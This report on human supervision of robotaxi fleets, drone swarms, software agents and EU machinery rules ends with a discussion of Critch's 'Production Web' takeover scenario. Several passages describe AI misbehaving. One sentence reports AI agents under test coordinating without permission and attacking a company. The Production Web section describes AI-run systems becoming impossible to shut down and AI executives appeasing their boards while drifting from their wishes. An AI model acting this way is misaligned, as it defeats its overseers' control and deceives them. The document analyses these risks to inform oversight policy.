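| One answer serves five cars | 50 | 1 minute |

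Doubling the team of assistants would still leave most of the fleet stopped. Keeping up with 3,200 requests an hour would take 54 assistants, while seven would be enough on a normal day. A company could train other employees to step in, though in the example they would have to start within minutes. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should make sure operators have backup assistants for catastrophic failures.

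Waymo mainly chose *fewer requests*. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there can cross dark signals without asking. In the example, the backlog would stop growing if each car sent a request only once every 80 minutes. But Waymo has given up a safety check in the conditions it was designed for. This may be a good trade, since the fleet crossed thousands of dark signals that day, but Waymo hasn't said how often an assistant's answer prevented a mistake.

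*Grouped answers* save the most time of the options in the table. An assistant could confirm once that the lights at a crossing are off, and the answer could go to all five cars waiting there. Each car would still need its own answer about whether the crossing is clear at that moment. A wrong shared answer would also mislead all five cars. Marking a whole region is the most extreme form of grouping, since one decision applies to every car in it.

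A *safe default* is what a car does when it gets no answer. If each car pulled over and parked after two minutes without an answer, at most about 107 cars would be standing at crossings at any one time, instead of 650. Passengers would still be stranded, but fire engines could get through. Of the four remedies, this one depends least on correctly forecasting the number of requests. But a car in a traffic jam may not be able to reach the kerb.

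Waymo had that problem on 4 July 2026, when its cars idled in holiday traffic jams until their batteries ran out and then blocked the streets for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Waiting is not a safe state for a car whose battery is running down. Telling the fleet about dark signals couldn't have helped, because traffic had stopped the cars.

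All four remedies work better if the company notices the surge early. Waymo has added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. On the day of the blackout, it suspended the service almost an hour after the surge began. In the example, more than 630 cars would come to a standstill in 55 minutes.

### The hearing in March 2026

On 2 March 2026, a committee of the Board of Supervisors, San Francisco's elected council, questioned Waymo's managers. The managers apologised and took responsibility for the poor communication with the city. They also described better training for the people who answer the emergency hotline and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Under questioning, they gave the figure of 70 assistants, but according to SFCTA, they wouldn't say how long cars had blocked traffic, how many cars each assistant handled, or when the company would have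 enough capacity to respond faster.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained that city crews had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo. She said they had moved many of the stalled cars, but Waymo's filing mentions only two. Even two can matter if a crew has to move a car before reaching a fire. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that at one scene, a Waymo car drove into an area the fire department had told the company to avoid, and a firefighter had to leave his work to deal with it.

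Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had called the hearing, objected that some of the assistants work in the Philippines. Their number probably mattered more than their location, since a local team of the same size would have faced the same queue. He made a stronger point when he compared the wait of more than 50 minutes that the city had just described with the requirements of a new state law. The law lets emergency services tell robotaxis to keep out of an area and, by Mahmood's account, requires a response within 30 seconds.

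Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, instead told CBS News that less human interference would make the cars safer. He said that they could have pulled over without a phone connection, and that regulators had required one. The queue is partial evidence for his view, because a car that needs no confirmation can't get stuck waiting for it. But somebody still has to be able to call the fleet back when its software makes a mistake.

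Waymo told the Commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address. This is hard to accept, because the company's main fixes deal with dark traffic signals and the next emergency may be of a different kind. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout a warning of what could happen in an earthquake. He and Cummings want to require additional permits for operators whose fleets exceed a certain size. A legal commentary from Stanford CIS calls for emergency plans that also cover lost communications and overwhelmed retrieval crews, and for local officials to help write them.

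San Francisco can't impose such rules itself because the state regulates robotaxis. After the traffic jams of 4 July, Mayor Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### When the connection fails: Wuhan

More assistants don't help if the cars can't reach them. Baidu's robotaxis may have had this problem in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when they stopped in the middle of main roads. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

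Many cars stopped at once, but the exact number is uncertain. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) gives at least 100, a figure from a traffic officer in a video. A commentary published 100 days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100.

The cause is even less certain. The police described a system failure, and a recorded message in one car gave a "network issue" as the reason, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. The commentary says, without giving a source, that the cars lost their link to Baidu's cloud, which triggered a built-in rule to stop where they were. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the commentary is right, this was a common-cause failure, made worse by a stopping rule that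 was safe for one car on a quiet street but not for 100 cars on main roads.

Police reported no injuries. Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. The commentary mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger who spent almost two hours on an elevated road. As in San Francisco, some people couldn't get through to the company. One passenger made more than 20 calls before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), but another reached a person within seconds.

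Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan and brought it back to some outer districts about four months later. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that China had also stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles (The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*), but Reuters couldn't verify this. China's response is better documented in a draft national standard from June 2026. The standard would require a car to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with its own systems, so regulators would no longer leave the safe default to the manufacturer.

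### One person and more than 100 robots

Under different conditions, one person can direct many more machines than the blackout suggests. In a November 2021 test funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one "swarm commander" at a time directed more than 100 drones and ground robots in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*). By this report's definitions, the robots were mostly a fleet, because a central dispatcher passed on the commander's orders and assigned many of the tasks.

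The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan that the commander could start with one command. During the mission, the commander gave groups of robots further orders, such as to inspect the outside of a building. The dispatcher chose suitable robots nearby and sent each its instructions. The robots found their own routes.

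The robots also solved routine problems without the commander. A drone's battery lasted about 20 minutes, but missions could last three hours or more. When a battery ran low, the drone called a replacement and flew back. If 100 drones had each needed a minute of the commander's attention every 20 minutes, they would have created 300 minutes of work an hour, enough for five people.

The researchers recorded data on four components of the commanders' workload, which were thinking, speaking, listening and physical effort, and used a model to supply a value for the fifth, looking. A program combined all five into an estimate of overall workload and classified it, for example as normal or an overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*.

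Only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates showed an overload. That share of a three-hour mission would be about six minutes. In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams said that overloads typically lasted three to five minutes and occurred in very stressful situations, such as a day with 29-mile-an-hour winds. Preparing a new order also raised the workload, but starting the prepared plan hardly changed it. The commanders completed their missions and said they had never felt unable to continue.

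The result is impressive but doesn't transfer directly to a taxi company. Both commanders belonged to the team that built the system, and they had trained with it. Missions could also mix simulated vehicles with real ones. Above all, the commander usually decided when to give an order, whereas Waymo's assistants had to respond whenever a car sent a request. The average was low, but the overloads came in bad conditions, when a supervisor matters most. The windy day was the test's closest equivalent to a blackout, because one cause disturbed many drones at once.

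*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same programme, which aimed to have a single operator command more than 150 vehicles. Adams argues that this is possible if the vehicles can recover from most surprises on their own and need a person less often than every ten minutes. Waymo's cars may well meet that condition on an ordinary day. A company that wants to know how many assistants it needs should therefore test its fleet on its worst day, for example by switching off all the traffic lights in a simulated city.

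### Software agents that don't ask

Purchasing agents can create the same kind of queue if they refer unusual orders to a manager and a port closure makes every order unusual. The manager still has some control, because the agents wait for an answer. But agents don't always ask first. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test coordinated without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

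Supervisors therefore also need monitoring that doesn't depend on the agents' requests. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated systems that watch what agents do and either stop them or alert a person. It warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 100 actions an hour and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. Dismissing the 1,000 false alarms each hour, at a minute each, would occupy 17 people full time. A less sensitive monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% would need only two people, but it would probably miss more real failures.

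## Stopping machines by law: the EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, companies that sell machines in the European Union must design them to meet new rules on how people stop, restart and supervise them. The rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. The rules cover warehouse carts and robot arms, but Article 2 excludes motor vehicles, such as the robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco.

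Article 54 sets the date from which the Regulation applies. Industry groups have asked for parts of it to start later, but the amendments of July 2026 did not change the date. RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, a webinar announcement from a Swedish research institute, still gives the same date. Under Article 52, dealers may keep selling machines that reached the market under the old directive before then. Most fleets in use in 2027 will therefore have been built to the old rules.

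### Emergency stops and machines that work together

The design requirements are in Annex III. Section 1.2.4.3 requires almost every machine to have at least one emergency stop device. The exceptions are hand-held or hand-guided machines and those on which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. The device must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must also trigger a protective movement, such as opening a press that has closed on someone's hand. It must work in every operating mode, and it is only a backup for fences, sensors and other protection.

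Article 3(1)(d) treats several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to function "as an integral whole" for the same end. The manufacturer of such an assembly must also assess the risks that arise from interactions between the machines. Section 1.2.4.4 requires stop controls that can also halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. One button therefore doesn't have to stop everything. Engineers call the machines that a stop device halts its *span of control*, and somebody has to choose it for each site.

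Section 3.3.3 exempts the "travelling function" of mobile machines, such as carts, from the whole of section 1.2.4. Read literally, this means that neither the emergency stop rule nor the rule on assemblies applies to a cart's driving, though both still apply to a lifting platform or an arm mounted on it. The regulation still requires that a driving cart be able to slow down, stop and stay still safely with every load and on every floor its maker allows. An autonomous cart must also drive inside a protected zone or detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk requires it. No section therefore specifically requires a button that halts forty driving carts, and the need for one follows from the manufacturer's general duty to reduce risks.

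### Three ways to stop a machine

The Regulation leaves most of the engineering to technical standards. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three *stop categories*.

| Category | What the control system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power to the motors at once | Nothing steers the movement while it runs down |
| 1 | Brakes with the motors, then cuts the power | The motors and their controller must still work |
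| 2 | Brakes with the motors and leaves the power on | A fault could set the machine moving again |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits a short interruption, such as an arm waiting for the next part. Section 1.2.4.2 calls this an "operational stop" and allows it as long as the machine monitors that it is standing still.

A quick stop can be more dangerous than a slower one. Suppose a cart travelling at two metres per second takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at two metres per second squared. It travels 0.4 metres before braking and one metre while braking, a total of 1.4 metres. Braking twice as hard, at four metres per second squared, would reduce the total to 0.9 metres. But if the cart carries a shelf whose centre of gravity is 1.2 metres above the floor and 0.4 metres behind the front edge of its base, the shelf starts to tip when braking exceeds 9.8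 × 0.4 / 1.2, or about 3.3 metres per second squared. The harder stop exceeds that limit, so it could tip the shelf onto the person it was meant to protect.

### Forty carts, a hot part and a person on the floor

In a hypothetical foundry, a robot arm is lowering a 500°C casting onto a tray held by a cart. Another 39 carts are working in the hall. A worker falls in an aisle just outside the arm's reach, and a colleague hits the emergency stop.

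If the button cuts all power at once, brakes lock the arm in mid-air. A gripper that needs power or compressed air to hold on may then drop the casting, which sections 1.2.1 and 1.2.6 forbid. A gripper held closed by a spring keeps its grip, but nobody can lower the hot casting without switching the arm back on. The carts stop where they are, some in doorways and some in the aisle that the first-aiders need, and their brakes make them hard to push aside.

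A better response gives different machines different commands.

| Machines | Command |
|---|---|
| The arm | Set the casting down on the tray, then stop and cut the power |
| The cart under the arm | Stay still until the casting is down, then cut the power |
| Three carts near the worker | Brake, then cut the power |
| Six carts in doorways and on the rescue route | Drive slowly to a free bay and wait there |
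| The other 30 carts | Stop and wait with the power on |

A sensible general command can easily go wrong. If the cart under the arm followed an order to clear the area, the casting would land on the floor. The right commands also depend on where the worker is. If he had fallen within reach of the arm, the arm should stop at once, because a casting hanging in the air would be the smaller danger.

There is still a good case for stopping everything. When nobody knows where the person is, any of the six carts could hit him if it keeps driving. A selective stop also needs sensors and software that a plain power cut doesn't, and these can fail. The colleague at the button has no time to choose which machines to stop, so the designer has to sort them into zones beforehand and make the carts stop whenever the position data are missing.

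A wide span of control can also reduce safety by making recovery slow. If somebody has to spend two minutes checking each cart that has lost power, a full stop takes 80 minutes to clear and the selective stop takes eight. Workers who know that the button will halt production for more than an hour may hesitate to press it.

### Who may restart, and what happens when the network fails

Releasing an emergency stop must never start the machine. It only permits a restart, which somebody must order separately. Section 1.2.3 applies the same principle to every other stoppage but lets a machine in automatic operation restart by itself if this creates no danger. For example, a cart that has stopped for a passer-by may drive on by itself.

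Before a machine starts, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must block the start while someone is there. If neither is possible, section 1.2.2 requires a warning signal and enough time for people to get away. An operator can't see all of a hall full of racks, so a large fleet will usually need sensors or a siren. If the order of restarting affects safety, devices must enforce the right order. In the foundry, for example, the cart under the arm shouldn't leave until someone has checked that the casting is on the tray.

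The European Union lets the employer decide which employee may give the order. The employer should choose someone who knows why the machines stopped.

Under section 1.2.6, losing or regaining a network connection must not create a dangerous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly, drop what it is holding or fail to carry out a stop command it has already received. The manufacturer may otherwise decide whether a cart stops or keeps driving when the connection is lost. The cart may drive on to the end of its released route, as carts do under VDA 5050, only if its own sensors still protect people.

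A cart without a connection can't receive a new stop command either, so engineers often have the controller send a signal several times a second and make the cart stop if none arrives within a set time. Section 3.3.3 requires this of remote-controlled machines. With a limit of five seconds, a cart moving at two metres a second travels ten metres before it starts to brake. But with a short limit, the cart stops at every gap in the radio signal. If each of 40 carts had three such gaps an hour, the fleet would make 120 needless stops an hour.

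### The supervisor of autonomous machines

The old directive assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. The new Regulation adds a *supervisor*, a person who watches autonomous mobile machines remotely but not constantly. Where relevant, Section 3.2.4 requires a "supervisory function" that gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and an alert when something dangerous or unforeseen needs attention. The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.

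Section 3.3 requires the machine to perform its own safety functions even while it follows the supervisor's orders. This division of work is sensible because a cart's scanner reacts much faster than a person looking at a screen. A working scanner also keeps the cart from hitting somebody if a tired supervisor gives it a wrong order.

Two of the conditions are harder to defend. The supervisor may act only while able to see the machine's working area, directly or on a screen, and only while its protective devices are working. This is clearly right for a remote start, but the text also covers stopping, so a supervisor whose camera had failed in a fire couldn't stop the carts remotely. This is probably a drafting mistake, and a manufacturer would do well to ask the authorities before building the restriction into a machine.

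Section 3.2.4 also prohibits the machine from operating while the supervisory function is inactive. If a lost connection counts as inactivity, one broken network switch stops every cart in the hall at once, wherever they are. The definition includes the phrase "non permanent surveillance", which suggests that a short gap might be acceptable, but the European Union doesn't specify how short.

The regulation also sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. A manufacturer could meet every requirement of section 3.2.4 for a single cart, and a company could then buy forty and assign one person to supervise them all. Section 1.7.1.1 prohibits information that overloads the operator, but the manufacturer of the whole system has to judge in the risk assessment whether forty simultaneous alerts would breach that rule.

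### Machines that learn

Section 1.2.1 contains special rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which means behaviour that changes through learning:

- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times, so that it remains safe.
- Where software ensures a safety function, the system must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

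Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a danger, even during a learning phase. A cart may learn to avoid an aisle that is usually crowded, but it may not learn to drive closer to people because they generally step aside. The manufacturer must also consider in advance how the machine's behaviour could develop over its lifetime. This is difficult for a model that turns camera images directly into movements. A separate program that blocks any movement outside a fixed space is easier to check than the model.

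When a "self-evolving" learning system performs a safety function, Annex I, Part A, requires an outside body to assess it. The European Union doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a camera program that learned to recognise people before it was sold and hasn't changed since. If it doesn't, the program could still fall under Part B, which includes devices that detect people and lets the manufacturer do the assessment itself if it follows a suitable standard.

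### Tampering, and the dispute about dates

Section 1.1.9 covers tampering. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a dangerous situation. Unitree's walking robots would have failed this requirement if an attacker could use their Bluetooth flaw to make them move dangerously. Manufacturers must protect the software and data that matter for safety, and the machine must be able to show which safety software it is running. It must also collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not. Under section 1.2.1, records of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years.

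These records serve only to prove to the authorities that the machine meets the requirements. A fleet operator that wants access to them after an accident should secure it in the purchase contract.

Manufacturers object mainly to the timetable. CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint letter from industry groups published by the makers of agricultural machinery, asked in January for these provisions to start later. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, industry wants them to apply from 11 December 2027. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products generally, begin that day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The technical standard for section 1.1.9 is also late, so manufacturers have had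 little time to work with it.

The complaint about doing similar work twice within eleven months is fair, especially for small firms that can't find security specialists. But a cart sold in 2027 may well still be running in 2037, and a design weakness could last as long. Industry groups also wanted at least two more years before outside bodies assess learning safety systems, but the July amendments granted neither request.

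### What the standards add

A manufacturer that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has officially listed for this purpose, can presume that its machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't must show in another way that its machine meets those requirements. Three documents matter most for the foundry, the third of which is not a safety standard.

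| Document | What it fixes | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Safety of industrial robots and of the cells they work in | Robot makers (part 1) and the firms that install robots (part 2) |
| ISO 3691-4 | Brakes, speeds, detection of people and operating zones for driverless trucks | Truck makers and the firms that prepare the site |
| VDA 5050 | Messages between a coordinator and its robots | Makers of fleet software and of mobile robots |

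The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share their workspace with people. It also made the requirements for safety functions more explicit and added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. In the foundry, ISO 10218 would guide the arm's brakes and gripper, while ISO 3691-4 would guide how soon a cart detects the worker and how much distance it needs to stop.

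The arm's maker doesn't know that a cart will stand underneath, and the cart's maker doesn't know about the casting, so neither accounts for the risk of using the machines together. VDA 5050 can carry the order for the cart to stay put but doesn't guarantee that it arrives. That leaves the risk to the firm that combines the machines. Under Article 3(18), a company that builds a machine for its own use counts as its manufacturer. A foundry that buys an arm from one firm and carts from another, then runs them under one coordinator, may therefore become the legal manufacturer of the whole assembly without having planned to.

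### Human oversight after the 2026 Omnibus

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, decide not to use them and halt them in a safe state. Such requirements were due to apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. It requires the European Commission to add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission adds them, people who oversee AI in machines can rely only on the Machinery Regulation's existing rules. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German commission for occupational safety and standards, says the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

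Few machines may be affected at first. The Machinery Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, where the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) includes a memorandum by the UK government. In it, the government lists human oversight among the requirements to be carried over but expects relatively few machines to count as high-risk. To qualify, a product must be of a type listed in Annex I, and its AI must either serve a safety purpose or be able to endanger people or property if it fails. AI that only improves performance or convenience is excluded.

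In the foundry, a learned camera program that detects the fallen worker could qualify. The coordinator that plans routes for forty carts probably wouldn't, although its plan determines how many carts are near the worker. The duty would then apply to the part people are least able to oversee while it runs, because the camera program decides in a fraction of a second. A person can study its records afterwards and take a cart out of service, but can't correct a missed detection in time.

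EUROGIP, a French body on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that lawmakers wanted to reorganise the duties, not eliminate them, and that the real effect depends on what the Commission writes. One duty seems to have been lost. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the firm that *uses* a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. This article no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and it is not on the European Union's list of articles to carry over. Annex III would be an odd place for it anyway, because the annex regulates how manufacturers design machines. Workplace safety law still obliges employers to train their staff, but a foundry could meet that general duty and still have nobody on the night shift with the authority to stop the fleet.

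### American practice

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Its workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, such as those for guarding machines and locking off their power during maintenance. Employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, is voluntary, as is R15.08, which covers industrial mobile robots.

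The main legal burden in the US therefore falls on the employer, whereas in the EU the manufacturer has to show that a machine is safe before selling it. The American approach has one advantage for mixed fleets, because only the employer can see the arm, the carts and the people together. But an employer can't redesign a gripper that drops its load when the power fails. EU employers have duties too, but the new Regulation does little to connect them with the manufacturer's.

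### Which networks the Regulation covers

The Regulation works best for one site with one operator. If a single company runs the arm and the carts under one coordinator, they probably form an integral whole, and somebody has to assess the risks they create together. If two companies in the same building run separate fleets that share a lift, nobody controls the machines as a whole. Each fleet can meet the requirements even if no manufacturer has examined what happens when carts from both fleets go to the lift during a fire alarm.

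The regulation is also weak on changes made after the sale, because many updates that change how a fleet behaves won't count as a "substantial modification". For example, a new version of the coordinator might double the number of carts in an aisle. Under Article 3(16), this is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer hadn't planned for it, it increases the risk, and it requires new protective devices or extra measures for stability or strength.

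The Regulation also protects people, and in some cases animals, property and the environment, but not production. Jaguar Land Rover's factories were safe in this sense while they stood idle, and Annex III would not have required a plan to restart them.

The Machinery Regulation does not cover purchasing agents. Under Article 3(1), a machine generally needs at least one moving part, and purchasing agents are software. If the agents of a hundred firms all rush to buy the same motor, no single manufacturer has built the combined system, no supervisor can see all of it, and nobody can halt all the orders the way an exchange can halt trading.

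## The "Production Web": an economy of automated firms that nobody can stop

A rush by purchasing agents to buy the same motor would normally end once the warehouses were full or managers stepped in. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes the *Production Web*, a network of firms in which no such limit remains. Andrew Critch, who wrote it, is an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader. The story is fictional and nothing like it exists as of October 2026, but firms already take small versions of its first steps.

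### How the story goes

Software companies start selling "management assistants", programs that read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the programs can also direct staff, so they automate most of their own jobs. Firms that don't do this lose business to their competitors.

The most automated firms negotiate faster and close more deals, and they form a small economy by trading with each other. They supply raw materials, land, buildings and electricity, and a new kind of factory uses robots to build almost anything. Together they can operate without input from any other firm. One of them develops a program that writes software, including better management assistants. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced their staff with programs and robots, and given the departing workers generous retirement packages.

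At first people are better off, because goods are cheap and plentiful. But human-run banks are too slow for the firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies. Regulators then lose the payment records they used to check. The courts can't help, because in antitrust cases they look for harm to consumers, and consumers are enjoying low prices. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or "merely appeasing humanity".

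By the time everyone agrees that the firms are harmful, people depend on them for basic needs, and their facilities are too well defended to shut down. People gradually run out of farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need, and nobody survives. No single company or AI system causes the disaster.

### A result that doesn't depend on who does what

Critch told several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and how it benefits society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries either do the same or fall behind. Every version ends the same way, and Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends toward the same result whichever agents carry out its steps.

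His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is *robust* because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is *agent-agnostic* because anyone can walk at the front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be an easier way to keep one person away from the restaurant than diverting that person alone.

In the Production Web, competition keeps pushing industries toward full automation. Suppose ten haulage firms compete and one keeps its human dispatchers, which makes it 5% more expensive. If the higher price drives away its customers, the industry ends up fully automated, whichever of the ten held out. Making one firm's AI safer, or closing one firm, changes little because a competitor takes over its role. The earlier loop between a motor buyer and its supplier was similarly hard to fix because the fault lay in neither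 firm.

Critch therefore wants to change both the individual AI systems and the conditions under which firms compete. He doesn't think all such processes are bad. For example, he supports a proposal to use market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI, which could protect people regardless of who came up with the best rules.

### Five premises

As an argument, the story has five premises:

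1. Automated firms outcompete the others.
2. They come to need little from people.
3. Outsiders cannot understand what they do.
4. No owner or state can stop them without unbearable loss.
5. What they produce drifts away from what people need.

If the five premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, there would be a 17% chance that all were true. But they aren't independent, because the competition that pushes firms to automate also speeds up their deals and makes them costlier to stop. So multiplying the probabilities probably understates the risk, as it did for the three warehouse controllers that ran the same program.

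### Competition, and how much firms need people

The story depends on automation winning almost everywhere, which is harder to believe than that it often wins. DaimlerChrysler's self-organising line worked well but still lost to simpler equipment that cost less. A commenter on Critch's post objected that the scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to what efficient firms do.

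*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds another reason why automation could replace workers, even where it costs more than their wages. Employers pay social contributions and follow wage and safety rules for human workers, while AI systems have few equivalent costs. If a clerk earns $40,000 and costs the employer another $10,000 in contributions, the employer saves $5,000 by replacing the clerk with a program that costs $45,000. A government could remove this part of the pressure to automate by changing its taxes.

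The premise that firms need little from people is far from true today. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and that about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Firms could also trade mostly with each other and still depend on people. Suppose automated firms spend 90 cents of every dollar of revenue on each other's goods, and the other ten cents go to owners, workers and the state. If people buy $100 billion of goods, the firms then buy $90 billion from each other, then $81 billion, and so on, for total sales of $1,000 billion. Although nine tenths of these sales are between firms, all of them depend on human customers. If people stopped buying, sales would shrink by a tenth in every round towards zero.

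The network could do without outside customers only if every dollar it received led to at least another dollar of purchases inside it. That would leave nothing for the owners to spend on themselves, so either they would have chosen to reinvest everything or the firms would have stopped paying them. The firms would also have to make every physical thing they need, down to spare parts for the power stations.

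### Understanding the firms and stopping them

The flash crash is some evidence that outsiders can lose track, since even complete trading records did not settle what ended it. A whole economy of such trades, some of them in private currencies, would be much harder to reconstruct.

But people don't always need to understand a network to halt it. The exchange's software could pause trading in the E-mini without identifying the cause of the crash because all the orders passed through one place. The Production Web has no such place. Regulators could create one, for example by requiring large payments to go through supervised banks, but Critch's version with competing countries shows how they might fail.

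Even if people could halt the firms, the loss might be too great. Jaguar Land Rover's plants reportedly could not run separately, and their five-week shutdown was costly enough that the government stepped in. A shutdown of that length would be worse for firms that supply food, because people cannot wait five weeks to eat.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disputes other parts of Critch's story, largely shares this worry. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, he argued, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could prevent them from reversing the change.

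Carl Shulman, another researcher, was more hopeful in the comments on Critch's post. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced more than $54 trillion of the world's output of about $130 trillion. He argued that these countries regulate companies and even invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and that they have avoided a nuclear war with each other. A handful of governments could agree on a slowdown and enforce it, provided their AI advisers gave them honest forecasts. Shulman still thought it possible, though unlikely, that the United States and China would knowingly take enormous risks.

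Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until it caused human extinction. This was a personal estimate, not a calculation.

### Why would a firm harm its own shareholders?

Christiano mainly objects to the last premise. Researchers call an AI system *aligned* if it does what the people it works for want. An aligned firm would also automate, join the network and produce as efficiently as it could, but Christiano could not see where it would use its resources against its shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI chief executive would try to secure them, and it would explain the danger to the board well before that. He wrote to Critch that "the main mystery about your story" was why the shareholders did so badly. In his view, the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that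 the individual AI systems are misaligned.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, an AI chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. These meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board accepts this because its competitors have done the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law might forbid anyway. Critch saw this as a failure of bargaining between firms.

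He illustrated the danger of small errors by noting that one multiplied by itself a million times is still one, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each decision preserved 99.99% of a firm's alignment and the losses compounded, a review that restored it every 1,000 decisions would keep it above 90%. With a review every 10,000 decisions, it would fall to 37% before each review. Real errors may cancel out or grow faster, so these figures only illustrate why the frequency of reviews matters. Another commenter suspected that the whole disagreement was about how much work such reviews take. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, Critch's firm starts out only slightly misaligned. If a review takes a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, the firm has a serious alignment problem from the start.

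Christiano was not persuaded. He considered an AI that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants a standard example of misalignment. He also doubted that firms that care about people would lose much ground. He estimated that if the average owner saves 99% of income and another saves 95%, the second owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

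The loss would be even smaller if both earned the same return on their savings. Suppose the economy grows by a factor G, the average owner saves a fraction S and earns a return R, and the other owner saves s and earns r. The other owner's share is then multiplied by

G^(sr/SR − 1).

The table uses Christiano's growth factor and an average savings rate of 99%.

| Owner who spends more on people | Share of the economy, compared with the start | Growth of own wealth |
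|---|---|---|
| Saves 95%, same return | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| Saves 50%, same return | 1% | 105-fold |
| Saves 95%, return a tenth lower | 28% | 2,800-fold |
| Saves 95%, return half as high | 0.8% | 83-fold |

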